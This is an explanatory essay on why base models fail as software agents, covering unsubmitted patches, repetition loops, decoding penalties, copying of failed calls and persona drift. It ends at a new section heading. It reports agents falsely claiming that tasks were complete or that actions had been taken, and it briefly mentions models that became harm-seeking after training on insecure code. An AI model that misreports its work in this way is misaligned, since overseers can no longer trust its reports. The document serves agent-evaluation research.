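A base model may leave a correct patch unsubmitted because it doesn't know the convention for submitting, or because it can't tell that the task is complete. The ASAP figures fit both explanations.

ASAP's reference prefix stops after three steps, so it shows the model how to run commands but not how to end a run. The tuned versions, which have probably trained on many complete runs, submit far more often. Adding a complete run on a different task to the prompt would test whether base models need only an example of the ending.

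Premature submissions are harder to explain this way, because a model that submits before editing anything can evidently produce the submit tag. It may have learned that runs end with a submission without learning what work has to come before it.

Tuned models provide the best evidence that judging completion is a separate problem. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 multimodal models on tasks in simulated homes, such as turning on a lamp. The agent saw only camera images and was not told whether its actions had worked. It had to end each task with a report. They scored whether the agent reached the goal and, separately, whether it also reported the result correctly.

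Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B both reached the goal in about 40 percent of tasks, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported correctly in 37.1 percent of all tasks, compared with only 17.4 percent for InternVL3.5-38B. In 201 of the 399 tasks where InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal, it never reported and mostly kept moving around. The models had instructions on how to report, so a missing report doesn't necessarily mean that a model doesn't know the convention for reporting.

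Other models reported success far too often. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a false report in 69.9 percent of tasks. Across the ten models that Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail, between 65 and 88 percent of false success reports came when the agent had made no progress. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the task, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

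Chen and colleagues also told the agents when something blocked their path or an object was too far away. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 points, but it ran out of steps more often, by 8.5 points, and its success rate rose by only 0.9 points.

Even much stronger models often misjudge whether they have finished. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine frontier models a series of large programming requests, with two to four hours for each. Of the failed attempts, only 12 percent came within five minutes of the time limit, and in 52 percent the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. Work reported this way still failed the tests 57 percent of the time, only slightly below the 65 percent for all attempts. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In one case, the public tests included two checks of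 a page-layout feature, while the hidden tests had 22.

Given these results, teaching a base model to submit is unlikely to solve the whole problem. It would probably turn many correct but unsubmitted patches into proper submissions, but also turn some unfinished runs into false claims of success.

A base model's probabilities could help separate the two explanations. An evaluator could take a successful run by another agent, find the point where the transcript first shows that the bug is fixed, and compare the probability the model gives the submit tag just before and after it. If the probability rises sharply but is still low, the model responds to signs of completion but doesn't reliably follow the convention. If it hardly changes, the model probably can't tell that the task is complete.

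## Why does it repeat the same text or the same action?

A base model can get stuck within a single generation and write the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. It can also get stuck over many steps and issue the same command again and again. In the file search, a loop within one generation would look like this:

```
Thought: I can search all files for a port setting. I can search
all files for a port setting. I can search all files for a port
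```

When the model keeps repeating the same text, it never gets to its action, so the parser finds no command. When it repeats `grep -rn "port =" .` at every step, each copy is a valid action. The scaffold runs each copy and adds a result after it, which should make a different command more likely.

### Each copy makes the next one likelier

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how earlier copies of a sentence affect its probability. They trained a 750-million-parameter model only on Wikipedia articles, repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the model's context, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. For example, such a model is more likely to continue with "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" than after "I love" alone.

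A single earlier copy of the text raised the probability of more than 90 percent of its tokens. The average probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. This happened even with strings of random words, although ordinary sentences, which were more probable to begin with, gained faster. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the sentences it produces have a high probability from the start and are especially easy to repeat.

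The effect matters because a loop continues only if the model repeats many tokens in a row. If the model continues the loop with probability $r$ at each token, it completes another copy of a 25-token sentence with probability $r^{25}$, which is 7 percent for $r=0.9$, 78 percent for $r=0.99$ and 98 percent for $r=0.999$. A few copies can therefore raise $r$ enough to turn an unlikely repetition into a loop that the model rarely leaves.

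### Training data and copying circuits

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. In the Wikipedia corpus that Xu and colleagues used, such repetitions make up about 0.02 percent. But ordinary text does repeat words and phrases, and Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, trace the loops to these. They measured repetition as the share of adjacent word pairs that are not new:

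$$\text{rep-2}=1-\frac{\text{number of different pairs}}{\text{number of pairs}}.$$

Li and colleagues sorted each of five collections of text by this measure, divided it into six parts and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text wrote more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition in their data more than tenfold. The parts could also have differed in other ways, such as subject matter, but repetition in the output also fell sharply when they hid some of the repeated phrases from the model's attention during training. This suggests that the repetition in the data was itself a cause.

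They also fine-tuned the base model Llama-2-7B on different sets of instructions and answers.

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Repeated pairs in the tuning data (percent) | Repeated pairs in the output (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 47.8 |
| Tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction set | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Tuned on Alpaca and Wikipedia-based examples | 9.7 | 41.6 |
| Tuned on Wikipedia-based examples only | 10.3 | 54.1 |

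Instruction tuning didn't stop the repetition unless the tuning examples contained little repetition themselves. In the OPT family of models, repetition fell steeply as size increased to 6.7 billion parameters and slowly after that, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a great deal.

The model's mechanism for copying text offers a more detailed explanation. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a kind called an induction head, which completes patterns. If the text contains A followed by B, and A then appears again, the induction head predicts B. It relies on an earlier layer, which records at B that the previous token was A. At the second A, the induction head uses that record to find B and raises B's probability.

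*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight of the small open models it examined, including the base model Pythia at several sizes. Disabling the strongest head made the models worse at copying. Disabling the ordinary processing block in the same layer did at least comparable damage, so copying doesn't depend on the heads alone. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), some neurons in these blocks amplify the copying signal from the heads.

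Developers can't simply remove these circuits, because base models in an agent loop depend on learning from examples in the prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which disabling induction heads destroyed most of a model's ability to do this. That ability probably lets base models learn ASAP's layout from a few steps of another agent's run.

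### Repeating for lack of anything better

A model may also repeat itself because it can't produce a correct continuation. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with lists that run out of correct answers. One prompt begins "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings" and ends with the number 1. The rings have only five colors, so a model that continues the list past five has to repeat some or add incorrect ones.

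Ivgi and colleagues tested base and tuned versions of several model families. Small Pythia models mostly repeated earlier answers, while larger ones made up more new answers. When asked for facts about people who don't exist, Pythia models with less than a billion parameters invented about 15 percent of their answers, and larger ones invented over 30 percent. The same shift happened during training. Pythia-6.9B mainly repeated itself after 2 to 4 billion tokens, then gave more correct answers and more false ones as training continued. Instruction tuning usually moved models further from repetition toward invented answers.

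The order also appeared within a single output, where a model would start with correct answers, then give false ones and finally repeat itself. Ivgi and colleagues therefore regard repetition as the simplest of several behaviors that models fall back on under uncertainty.

A prompt that specifies 25 items pushes a model to fill 25 lines, particularly a base model continuing a document. But the models kept giving false answers even when the prompt left out the number and included examples of stopping instead.

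If a base model can't work out what to do after a failed search, it might repeat the earlier `grep` because that command at least fits the transcript. A stronger model in the same position may try a file path that doesn't exist, which looks more like progress and is harder for a scaffold to detect than a repeated command.

### The same loop from different causes

A model that lacks the right answer can still predict the next token in a pattern with near certainty, so repetition can be a sign of uncertainty even though Xu and colleagues measured near-certain probabilities. Different loops may also have different causes.

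In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of getting Pythia base models to repeat the same words. They first had the 1.4-billion-parameter model continue the openings of 16,000 human-written sentences using greedy decoding, and 82 percent of the outputs ended up in a loop. They then prompted the model with two copies of each repeated passage, without the original opening, and it continued the repetition every time.

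The model behaved differently in the two situations, even though the words were the same. In loops that arose from ordinary text, its confidence was high from the first copy, and many attention heads each contributed a little. When the prompt already contained copies, its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repetition. A few heads then produced most of the repetition, while some others reduced it. Two of the strongest copying heads were active in both situations, but in ordinary text they became fully active only after a couple of copies, so what starts a loop may differ from what keeps it going.

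An agent's transcript can resemble both situations. A thought that drifts into repetition is like the loops from ordinary text. A command that already appears twice in the transcript is more like the prompts with ready-made copies, although results and new thoughts separate the copies. Mahaut and Franzon didn't test copies separated in this way.

### Sampling at a higher temperature

The easiest remedy is to make the choice of tokens more random. If $s_w$ is the model's score for token $w$, sampling at temperature $\tau$ uses the probabilities

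$$P_\tau(w)\propto e^{s_w/\tau}.$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of a token that continues a loop over some other token. At a temperature of 0.7, the odds become about 700 to 1. At 1.5, they fall to about 21 to 1, but every other token in the command also becomes less reliable.

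Many programs combine temperature with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a probability of $p$. Qin and colleagues ran ASAP with a temperature of 0.7 and a $p$ of 0.95. These settings allow variety in ordinary text, but can fail to break an established loop. Once the next token in the loop has a probability above 95 percent, top-p sampling removes every other token, so the result is the same as with greedy decoding.

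Mahaut and Franzon found that top-p sampling often changed the words Pythia repeated, but with $p$ below 0.5, nearly all outputs still contained a loop. When the prompt already contained several copies of a passage, the model often kept repeating it even at high values of $p$, so randomness helps most before a loop has formed.

Ivgi and colleagues found that random sampling reduced repetition but produced more false answers. In an agent loop, the model could invent a file name instead of repeating a search.

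### Why penalties damage code

A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. In the most common version, with a penalty of $\theta>1$, the new score is

$$s_w'=\begin{cases}s_w/\theta & \text{if } s_w\ge 0,\\ s_w\,\theta & \text{if } s_w<0.\end{cases}$$

The penalty applies to both pointless loops and repetition that the syntax requires. Suppose a JSON object needs a closing brace. The brace has a score of 20, and the best token that hasn't appeared yet has a score of 16, so the brace is about 55 times as likely. A penalty of 1.3 reduces the brace's score to 15.4, and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. A penalty of 1.1 reduces it only to 18.2, and greedy decoding still picks the brace.

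*Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) found a similar drop in practice. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code model, had to write JSON objects that matched 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97 percent of the objects were valid. The share fell to 95.5 percent with a penalty of 1.1, the default in the popular program Ollama, and to 23 percent with a penalty of 1.3. Limiting the penalty to the last 64 tokens, as the program llama.cpp does by default, lowered the share at 1.3 further, to 12 percent. In structured text, the most recent tokens include many of the brackets and quotation marks that the model needs next.

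The same penalty setting also has different strengths on different models. Adding a constant to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it changes which scores are positive and how much the penalty lowers them. Hollows ran five models twice with a penalty of 1.3, once with 5 added to every score and once with 5 subtracted. The two outputs should have been identical but differed at 58 to 96 percent of positions. Applying the penalty to log-probabilities removes this inconsistency. It also brought valid JSON back to 97 percent at 1.3, but at least part of that improvement comes from this version suppressing repetition less at the same setting.

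Program code has the same problem as JSON. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) points out that symbols such as "=" and "(" have to recur throughout a program. An agent has to repeat even more text. After the first step, the closing tag's tokens have already appeared, so a penalty that covers the whole transcript makes the model less likely to write the tag that ends its next command. To finish the file search, the model also has to copy `settings/server.ini` exactly from the search result.

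Two other common penalties subtract from a token's score. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount once the token has appeared, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time it appears. Neither depends on where a model's scores lie relative to zero, but both lower the scores of tokens that the syntax requires. In long outputs, a frequency penalty can make even spaces and periods nearly unusable. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) shows a reasoning model that repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then moved on to another.

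Their own LZ penalty is based on sequences of tokens instead. It uses an idea from file compression, where a program saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a short reference to the earlier copy. Extending the copied passage by one more token takes almost no extra space, while a token that hasn't appeared recently has to be stored in full. The LZ penalty calculates how much space each possible next token would take and adds a fraction of that amount to the token's score, which favors tokens that break the repetition.

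Ginart and colleagues compared the text with the previous 512 tokens and added 0.15 points per bit. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the value ranges from about −1 to 17 bits, so the largest possible difference between two tokens is $18\times 0.15=2.7$ points. That changes the odds by a factor of about 15, which wouldn't break a loop when the odds of repeating are 1,000 to 1. The penalty probably works mainly by stopping loops before they become that strong.

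In tests on science and mathematics questions, the LZ penalty almost eliminated degenerate repetition without lowering scores, even with greedy decoding. The ordinary repetition penalty still left up to about 4 percent of outputs degenerate. Both models tested, QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-14B, were tuned for reasoning. Ginart and colleagues designed the method for natural language and warn that it may do worse when a task calls for repetition. Copying a long file path is one such task. The penalty checks only the last 512 tokens, so it can't detect a repeated command if a longer tool result separates the two copies.

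Another approach is to delete the repeated text from the stored data that the model's attention heads read. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) found that smaller models start looping sooner, and that some attention heads lock onto the recent repeated passage. Its program detects when this happens and deletes the passage. On tests designed to cause loops, the program reduced their frequency by more than 90 percentage points.

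### When the whole action comes back

Not every repeated action is a mistake. An agent should rerun its tests after each edit, because the edit may have changed the result. *DeLoop* (2026) therefore counts a repeated call as a loop only if it returns the same observation as before.

Such loops are common in tuned agents. On a set of programming-based tasks, *DeLoop* found that Qwen3-8B, a tuned model, proposed a call it had already made in 69.8 percent of tasks. A blocker that refused the repeated call and returned the earlier result made no real difference (71.3 percent). Additional training that used the repeated calls as its signal lowered the figure to 13.6 percent. A scaffold can therefore stop a repeated call from running without making the model less likely to propose it.

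Repetition and failure often occur together. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counted the steps at which an agent took the same action in the same state for at least the third time. Across three sets of text-based tasks, this happened in 159 of 334 tasks, and the agent failed 135 of those. Hard tasks may cause both the repetition and the failure, so these figures don't show how many tasks the agent would have solved without the loops. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), the agent was also less successful in conditions with more action loops, and it had fewer loops when its observations were noisier. Noise makes each step's text a little different, which might help break the repetition.

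### How a failed call invites its own repetition

Most scaffolds record a failed call and its error message in the transcript so that the model can avoid repeating the mistake. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this works on six small instruction-tuned models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). None of them was a base model.

The main tests used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts, calendars and messages. Each test took a correct call, such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and introduced an error, such as changing the tool name to `find_contacts`. Gumaan computed the probability that the model would write the faulty call before and after the transcript recorded it as a failure. Gumaan used the same faulty calls for every model, so the results don't depend on which mistakes each model tends to make.

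Let $c$ be the transcript before the attempt, $a$ the faulty call and $o$ the error message. The corrective gain is

$$G=\log P(a\mid c)-\log P(a\mid c,a,o).$$

A positive gain means the record of the failure makes the model less likely to repeat the call. Gumaan found that the average gain was negative for all six models, and that the gain was negative in at least 90 percent of cases for each model.

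The average was −17.38 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), or about −1.03 nats per token of the call. Gumaan describes this as multiplying the odds of each token by about 2.8, since $e^{1.03}\approx 2.8$, though the factor actually applies to the token's probability and is an average over the call. Over a whole call, the probability changes by a factor of many millions, but most of the faulty calls were extremely unlikely to begin with.

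Gumaan therefore also compared the faulty call with three alternatives, one of which was correct. The faulty call's share of the four candidates' combined probability rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. Greedy decoding never produced the exact faulty call before the failure, but afterwards it did so in 19 percent of cases on average. The smallest model repeated the call in 43 percent of cases, while Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B never did.

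The failure could have this effect because the call is now in the transcript for the model to copy, or because the model misunderstands the error message. To separate these explanations, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message $o'$, "Call recorded." The total effect then splits into two parts:

$$-G=\underbrace{\log P(a\mid c,a,o')-\log P(a\mid c)}_{\text{copying}}+\underbrace{\log P(a\mid c,a,o)-\log P(a\mid c,a,o')}_{\text{meaning}}.$$

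Copying accounted for 83 percent of the effect. The part due to meaning was small and also made repetition more likely, perhaps because the error messages mentioned the tool and its arguments again. In a second set of tests, three of the models had to repair short Python programs, and the scaffold showed them the interpreter's real error messages. The meaning of these errors made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the copying effect was far stronger.

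Copying also makes similar calls more likely, including the correct one, which often differs from the faulty call by only a word. But the correct call's log-probability rose by only 4.3 nats on average, so the faulty call still gained about 13 nats relative to it.

Gumaan then changed how the transcript recorded the failure. The next table shows the effect on two of the models, SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Positive numbers mean repetition was more likely than with the standard record.

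| Change to the transcript | Effect on repeating the call (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shorter error message | −0.28 |
| Longer error message with a hint | −0.20 |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | +0.07 |
| Error message that quotes the call | +0.71 |
| Failure placed before earlier successful steps | −0.88 |
| Same call fails twice | +3.33 |
| Same call fails three times | +4.03 |
| Description of the failure in place of the call | −16.37 |
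| Only a note that an attempt failed | −18.62 |

The first three effects are small enough to be due to chance. Repetition depended on how often the call appeared in the transcript. Removing the call had by far the largest effect, even when nothing explained what had gone wrong.

### Remedies that stop the loop but not the failure

Gumaan next let the tuned version of Qwen2.5-0.5B work on 24 office tasks by itself, with greedy decoding and up to six steps per task. In one version of the scaffold, a decoder ban stopped the model from writing any call that had already failed. The ban blocked only the last token of the failed call, because a corrected call may begin the same way. Another version replaced the failed call with a short description, such as a note that an argument was badly formatted. A third deleted the failed step and let the model try again.

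| Scaffold | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| Instruction not to repeat | 24 | 17 | 58 |
| Described failure | 16 | 8 | 33 |
| Decoder ban | 8 | 12 | 42 |
| Described failure and ban | 7 | 4 | 33 |
| Failed step deleted | 80 | 67 | 33 |

*All figures are percentages.*

Deleting the failure was the worst option because it restored the exact text that had led to the failed call, and greedy decoding always makes the same choice from the same text. Random sampling could produce a different call from that text, so this result doesn't rule out retries in a scaffold like ASAP.

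Neither the ban nor the description raised task success. In one task, the model converted 88 kilometers to miles correctly and then tried to save the result with a faulty command. With the standard transcript, it repeated that command until it ran out of steps. With the ban, it avoided exact repetition by adding pieces of the error message to the same command as an extra argument, which brought it no closer to a solution.

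The model also had problems that changing the transcript probably wouldn't fix. In 18 percent of its actions, it wrote prose instead of calling a tool, for example saying it had cancelled a meeting when it hadn't. The instruction not to repeat calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14, but didn't clearly reduce repetition. Gumaan has no firm explanation for this, and 24 tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

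The effect may be smaller in larger models. Within each model family, the larger versions had a less negative corrective gain, mainly because they copied less. Extending the trend suggests that the average gain would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but the estimate ranges from 20 to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Gumaan argues against relying on this estimate.

### Repeated actions in base models

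Qin and colleagues report the best figures for base models. In 300 runs per model, ASAP ended 3 percent of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's runs and 8 percent of MiMo-V2.5's because the model resumed repeating an action after a hint.

These numbers show that some base models can work for many steps without getting trapped, but they understate how often the models repeat themselves. They leave out every run in which the hint was enough to stop the repetition. They also miss cases where a model keeps searching for the same thing in slightly different words. Qin and colleagues describe MiMo's exploration as often long or repetitive. Both models were the strongest of the six in the main SWE-bench tests, and Qin and colleagues give no such rates for the four weaker ones, which may well loop more.

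Training on agent trajectories may reduce repetition. In the team's internal model, command loops became much less common in the pretraining stage that introduced this data. That stage also lengthened the context, which may have helped because the earlier checkpoint had to read transcripts longer than any it had trained on.

None of these studies measured the corrective gain of a base model. Induction heads form during pretraining, so the copying part should be present. The part due to meaning is harder to predict. A base model has had less training in recovering from errors, and a failed command may also lead it to predict more mistakes from the same author. But the web contains many forum threads in which an error message leads to a corrected command.

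Gumaan's method would suit base models well because it only computes the probabilities of fixed strings, so the model doesn't have to produce a valid call or stop in the right place. Running the method on the base and tuned versions of the same model, with the same plain-text transcript, would show whether post-training weakens copying or makes error messages more effective.

The remedies are also untested on base models. ASAP would be convenient for testing them because it already detects repeated actions. An experiment could compare its current hint with a version that replaces the failed command with a description, measuring how often the model repeats itself and how many bugs it fixes.

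## Does it keep the same role over a long run?

A base model can stop acting as the agent even if it never repeats a command. It has no character of its own, so at every step it infers from the transcript alone who is probably writing, and it continues in that voice. Researchers call a gradual move away from an assigned role "persona drift". They have mostly studied it in chat assistants, which, unlike base models, get a default role from post-training.

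In the file search, suppose the scaffold has just returned the line from `settings/server.ini` and opened a new thought. Drift could then take any of these forms:

| What the model writes after "Thought:" | What has changed |
|---|---|
| The agent found the file with one search, which shows how useful `grep` is. | The writer comments on the log instead of adding to it. |
| Hope that helps! If the server still won't start, post your settings below. | The agent has turned into someone answering on a forum. |
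| Exercise 2: change the port to 9000 and restart the server. | The writer has set a new task. |
| No idea what this file does. I'll delete it and see what breaks. | The agent is still at work, but far less competent. |

All four continuations come after the correct label, so no stop string catches them. A scaffold might detect the first three, because they are unlikely to lead to a sensible command. The fourth, the careless agent, is more dangerous because it writes a valid command that the scaffold will run.

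### How mistakes change the apparent author

Suppose the transcript fits two kinds of author. The model gives a probability of 0.9 to a careful engineer, who makes a mistake at 5 percent of steps, and 0.1 to a novice, who makes one at 40 percent. After $m$ mistakes in a row, Bayes' rule gives the engineer a probability of

$$P(\text{engineer}\mid m)=\frac{0.9\times 0.05^m}{0.9\times 0.05^m+0.1\times 0.4^m}.$$

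| Mistakes so far | Probability of the engineer | Predicted chance of a mistake at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 8.5% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.02 | 39% |

A correct step raises the odds in favor of the engineer, but only by a factor of about 1.6. A mistake divides them by 8, so it takes five correct steps to make up for one mistake.

Not every run has to get worse. If the model made mistakes as often as it predicted, the average mistake rate over many runs would stay at 8.5 percent at every step. About nine runs in ten would settle into the engineer's voice and one in ten into the novice's. Runs would get worse on average only if some mistakes had another source, such as a bug that the model can't understand. With these figures, the engineer tends to become a less likely author once the model makes mistakes at more than about 18 percent of steps. This may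 happen when a base model continues an expert's log on a problem beyond its ability, because it can imitate the expert's manner but not the expert's error rate.

### The model as a simulator

This view of base models comes largely from Janus, a pseudonymous writer who described them as simulators. According to *preface to simulacra and simulation selections from the work*, a model trained only to predict the next word imitates whatever process produced the text. It usually has too little information to be sure what that process was, so several authors remain possible.

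*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes characters from the simulator that produces them, which is the base model plus its sampling procedure and interface. The simulator only continues the text, even when a character is trying to fix a bug.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies the idea to chat assistants and proposes that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned in pretraining. Some of the evidence comes from models that expressed a wish to harm people after developers trained them to write insecure code. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the models inferring what sort of person would write such code. Training on the code changed those models' weights, whereas a base model in an agent loop only reads its bad code in the transcript. The experiments therefore support the same inference in agent loops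 only by analogy.

### Taking its own actions as evidence

The inference goes wrong in a particular way when the model itself wrote the text. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from recordings of the expert that leave out this knowledge. In the recordings, whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model picks a box at random, it therefore predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half:

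$$P(\text{prize}\mid a)=1,\qquad P(\text{prize}\mid do(a))=\tfrac12.$$

The notation $do(a)$ marks the choice as an intervention instead of evidence.

A second example shows how this delusion can outweigh feedback. The best of five slot machines pays out 75 percent of the time, and the others pay out 25 percent of the time. The expert picks the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, choosing a machine multiplies its odds that this machine, rather than any given other, is the best by $0.6/0.1=6$. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall only by a factor of $0.75/0.25=3$, so they end up twice as high as they were before the choice.

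Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 rounds. In two of the runs, the model settled on a wrong machine. In three other runs, which treated the model's choices as interventions, it found the best machine each time.

An agent could do the same with a diagnosis. If the model blames a settings file for a crash, edits the file and sees the same crash again, it may still give more weight to its earlier confident thought than to the failed fix. The problem nearly disappears when observations are informative enough. For example, a search result can show where the port number is, regardless of what the model guessed before. A failing test that fits several causes leaves much more room for delusion.

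To avoid the delusion, a model would have to treat its own text differently from everyone else's, and base models don't seem to. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is high when many next tokens are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain. The base version of OLMo-3-32B was about as certain when reading its own text as when reading text by other models. After supervised fine-tuning, it was more certain on its own text, but only in the assistant's turns of a chat. Further post-training extended the difference to text outside those turns.

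Greater certainty may not protect a tuned model from delusion and might even make the model stick to a wrong guess. G. and Lindsey didn't test agent loops, in which a model's own text alternates with tool output.

### Expecting a weaker player to finish the job

A model can also be wrong about who will take the later steps. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and all other sequences lose.

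Among players who choose at random, one in eight starts with a diamond and wins, and one in four starts with a heart and wins. A model trained on their games that has to produce a winning game therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would go on to choose diamonds and win every time. The model predicts the random players perfectly, but it chooses its first move as if a random player would make the remaining moves.

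A base model may avoid a repair that takes several correct edits in a row if most authors in its training data would have got one of the edits wrong. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, because the model's predictions about that data are already correct.

### Is it really inferring an author?

These arguments describe an ideal predictor. A real base model may not keep anything like an estimate of who is writing, and simple copying could produce much of the same behavior. After one malformed command, the model is likely to write another because it can copy the first, as in Gumaan's tests of failed calls. Copying would not explain a later mistake that has only carelessness in common with the earlier ones, but an estimate that the writer is careless would.

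The example with the engineer also treats mistakes as independent, which they rarely are. One hard bug can cause five failed commands in a row, and good engineers' logs contain plenty of failures. The author's response to a failure may be better evidence of skill. A failed command followed by a sensible diagnosis fits the engineer, and a model that has learned this from its training data would not switch to the novice so quickly.

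Some evidence suggests that base models represent something like characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in OLMo-3's internal activity that correspond to character traits after only 0.22 percent of pretraining. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) took a direction that separates the usual assistant from other roles in tuned models and added it to the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The models then completed sentences such as "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with religious callings.

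So the direction already had a related meaning before post-training, and moving the model along it changed who seemed to be speaking. Neither experiment shows that mistakes in a transcript move a base model along such a direction. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account of personas explains.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's earlier mistakes cause later ones. They gave Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, run as chat assistants, a list of words with a number for each. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models almost always got the first turn right, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, more than half of the runs contained a mistake by turn 15. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn,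 that would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones. An answer counted as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an earlier error didn't make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this effect self-conditioning.

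Larger models handled long histories better, but not histories that contained errors. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect after 100 turns when the history was correct, but both got worse as errors in the history increased.

Copying earlier answers can't explain this, because the correct total keeps changing. The model may still have picked up the looser pattern that answers in this text don't match the sums, without inferring that a careless author wrote them. Sinha and colleagues attribute the effect to the general tendency to produce the most likely continuation. If they are right, base models should show it too, since pretraining teaches them little besides predicting likely continuations.

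The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have directed these models toward success rather than likely text. The scaffold also deleted their earlier reasoning from the history, and Sinha and colleagues read the new reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers. A typical base-model transcript keeps every thought, so asking a base model to think before it acts may not help as much. In another test, Gemma3 models with written-out reasoning in their history still showed the effect.

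Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning outside arithmetic by reading annotated failures of agents on three benchmarks. They judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 48 percent of cases on ALFWorld, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20 percent on GAIA, a test for general assistants. These judgments are subjective, and an agent may also repeat a kind of mistake because the task is too hard for it.

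### Tool output and void turns

Tool output may also make a base model's responses worse, even when the model has made no mistake. In *SimpleTIR*, Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems over several turns with Python. They argue that the interpreter's output often differs from the model's pretraining data, which makes the model's next turn more random, and that the improbable tokens in that turn then make the following one worse. In one run they trace, the model's tokens were highly probable in the first turn, improbable stretches appeared in the second and third, and the fourth was nonsense.

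Such runs often contain what Xue and colleagues call a void turn, in which the model writes neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. It may break off partway through a program, repeat itself or end the text too early. Void turns occurred even though the scaffold suited a base model. It used no chat template, introduced results with the plain text "Code Execution Result:" and stopped generation after each complete block of code.

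One traced run doesn't show that tool output caused the collapse. Nor is it remarkable that the output was improbable, since few useful commands have predictable results. What may matter is whether the output surprises the model more than it expected. G. and Lindsey added single tokens to passages of web text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the token, $S=-\log p$ is the surprise of a token with probability $p$, and $\Delta H$ is the change in entropy, the result was roughly

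$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

For the base version of Llama-3.1-70B, $\beta$ was close to zero. Its uncertainty therefore rose after a token more surprising than expected and stayed about the same after one as surprising as expected. A list of unpredictable numbers need not raise the uncertainty of a model that was already predicting numbers, but an unfamiliar error message might. G. and Lindsey did not use tool output, so this explanation of void turns is untested.

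Xue and colleagues also scored the base models before any training, with and without Python:

| Untrained base model | MATH-500, text only | MATH-500, Python | AIME 2024, text only | AIME 2024, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.9 | 18.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.1 | 37.0 | 4.2 | 7.1 |

*Percentage of problems solved. AIME is a competition for strong school students.*

With access to Python, the smaller model's MATH-500 score fell by about two thirds. The larger model lost much less and did better on the harder test. Drift could explain part of the smaller model's loss, but so could faulty code or trouble with the answer format.

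### What happens over hundreds of steps

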